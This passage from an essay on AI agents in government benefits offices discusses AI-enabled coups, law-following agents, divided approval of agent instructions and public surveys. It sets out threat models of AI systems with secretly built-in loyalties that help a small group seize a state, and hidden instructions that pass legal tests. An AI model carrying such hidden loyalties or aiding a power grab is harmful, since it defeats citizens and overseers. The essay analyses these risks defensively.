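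*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to the seizure of a whole state. Leaders of coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. If AI systems could do enough of the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would need very few of them. The paper discusses systems that are openly loyal to a head of state, systems with secretly built-in loyalties, and a group that keeps the most powerful AI to itself. The argument concerns systems more capable than those of 2025, and there is no known case of such a coup. AI agents in a benefits office could help a coup by cutting off opponents' income, though they couldn't overthrow a government by themselves.

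### The case for obedient officials

Many people want officials to be easier to command. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) and *Seila Law* (2020), the US Supreme Court stressed that only the president and vice-president answer to voters nationwide. The Daily Economy's *Partisans Miss the Point by Debating the Unitary Executive* gives the usual conservative argument that the alternative to presidential control is rule by bureaucrats, though the article itself argues that Congress should take back its role. On this view, AI agents would restore voters' control over government by carrying out the elected leader's policy in every office.

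This argument is strong when the choices are lawful. If a party wins an election after promising to hold fewer claims, caseworkers who dislike the promise shouldn't be able to defeat it by working slowly. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter also accept that AI could make government more responsive to voters, and that giving a president more power to carry out his programme would have significant benefits.

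A government of proxies wouldn't necessarily be more accountable. Voters choose between a few candidates every few years, so the result is almost no evidence of their views on a specific issue such as organic labels. If a model guesses the president's opinion wrong, he can say that he never held it. Voters also can't punish abuses they haven't heard about, and disobedient officials exposed many past abuses. The legislature is elected too, so agents that obey a minister's order to ignore its laws aren't strengthening democracy.

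Bovens's first purpose for accountability, democratic control, supports obedience to lawful policies. His second, preventing concentrations of power, requires someone who can refuse unlawful ones. Human caseworkers did both, rather badly. A government that uses AI agents instead has to decide separately how much obedience it wants and how much ability to refuse.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

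O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to build AI agents that refuse to take illegal actions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal as a general duty on advanced agents to comply with the law, even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. The proposal is modelled on the law for human agents, such as employees and representatives, who must obey the law themselves so that their employers can't profit by having others break it for them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before entrusting them with public power.

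Law-following agents would refuse an order to delay payments in opposition districts, because it would be plainly illegal. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a harder test, because no court ruled on it for years. Whether a law-following agent would have sent the debt notices depends on who told the agent what the law was.

| Who interprets the law | Advantage | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ministry's lawyers | They know the field and can answer within hours | They work for the person giving the order |
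| The agents themselves | They can check every order | A mistaken reading could block a lawful policy everywhere at once |
| The supplier | It can build one reading into the product | It has no public authority |
| The courts | Their rulings bind the government | They are slow and usually need someone to bring a case |
| A legal office appointed by parliament | It is quicker than a court and independent of the minister | It could become timid or partisan |

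O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, needs reform so that it can't approve harmful uses of AI through biased opinions. They also ask whether developers could make AI agents comply with court orders automatically.

A workable arrangement would use several interpreters of the law. Court rulings would bind the agents immediately. If an order raised a serious legal doubt and would take money from people, the agents would hold off and refer it to the parliamentary legal office, and the minister could appeal to a court. Claimants would keep getting paid until the doubt was resolved. A doubtful order to pay people more could go ahead during the review, because a mistake would usually do less harm.

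Some parts of the law are also hard to apply to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many offences depend on intent, which has no straightforward meaning for an AI system, and that acts that are harmless when people do them may cause harm at AI's speed and scale. Rozenshtein doubts that anyone yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. Testing is difficult too, since an agent that passes many legal exams might still contain a hidden instruction to obey one person.

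Perfect obedience to the law could also be cruel. Suppose claimants must report a change in income within seven days or pay a €50 fine. Each year 20,000 people report late, and caseworkers fine only the 500 who do so repeatedly. Agents could lawfully fine all 20,000, raising €1 million instead of €25,000. Rozenshtein points out that legislators set harsh penalties assuming officials will overlook minor cases. Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019, so law-following agents would have kept ruining families until then, probably more efficiently than officials did. Such agents could do the job of an official who refuses to break the law, but officials would still be needed to warn that a law is unjust.

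### Dividing control of the instructions

A government can also limit how far any one person can change what the agents do. The minister might end holds or raise payments alone, but any instruction that cuts or delays payments to more than 1,000 people would need a second approval from a body that parliament appoints. The office would publish the change before it took effect. The software would have to reject such an instruction without both approvals, because a rule that exists only in a manual depends on the engineers to enforce it.

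The approvers need to be independent of one another as well as of the minister. If each of three approvers has a 10% chance of accepting an abusive order and they judge independently, the chance that all three accept it is 0.1%. If one leader appointed all three because they share his views, that chance could be close to 10%.

Divided control gives unelected people a veto over an elected minister. Allowing the veto only on legal grounds would reduce that problem, and so would letting parliament overrule it by a public vote. The supplier might still get round the approvals, so inspectors would have to check that the approved version is the one running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar precautions on a larger scale, including outside tests for secret loyalties and shared access to the most powerful systems.

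Rozenshtein asks whether the friction in a human bureaucracy helps protect Americans from tyranny. An office could keep some of that friction on purpose. For example, stopping payments to an entire town might require signatures from officials in several other regions, each of whom could refuse or go to the press. This would delay a justified order only occasionally, because few justified orders stop payments to an entire town.

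Laws setting such limits would be hard to pass. Rozenshtein notes that an American president can veto restrictions on his own power and narrowly interpret those that pass. It would be easier to adopt the limits before governments start using the agents, when no leader is yet used to governing with the agents and without the limits.

### Would people accept rule by AI?

Public support for giving AI a role in government depends heavily on the proposal people are asked about. In January 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom were against the idea.

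The average sample was only about 250 people per country, so the national figures could easily be off by six points. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and many respondents may have been expressing their opinion of politicians. They answered a question about giving AI some seats in a parliament that would still have human members, not about whether voters should be able to remove the AI.

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big, small or no role in a range of tasks. About 70% accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefit claims. The invented office's fraud agent does similar work, but someone who approves of AI searching for fraud might still want a person to decide whose rent money to stop.

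Neither survey could authorise such a system. Lazar compares political authority to consent, which people must be able to withdraw. Even if 90% of voters chose the agents this year, the agents would have authority over them only as long as they could vote the agents out.
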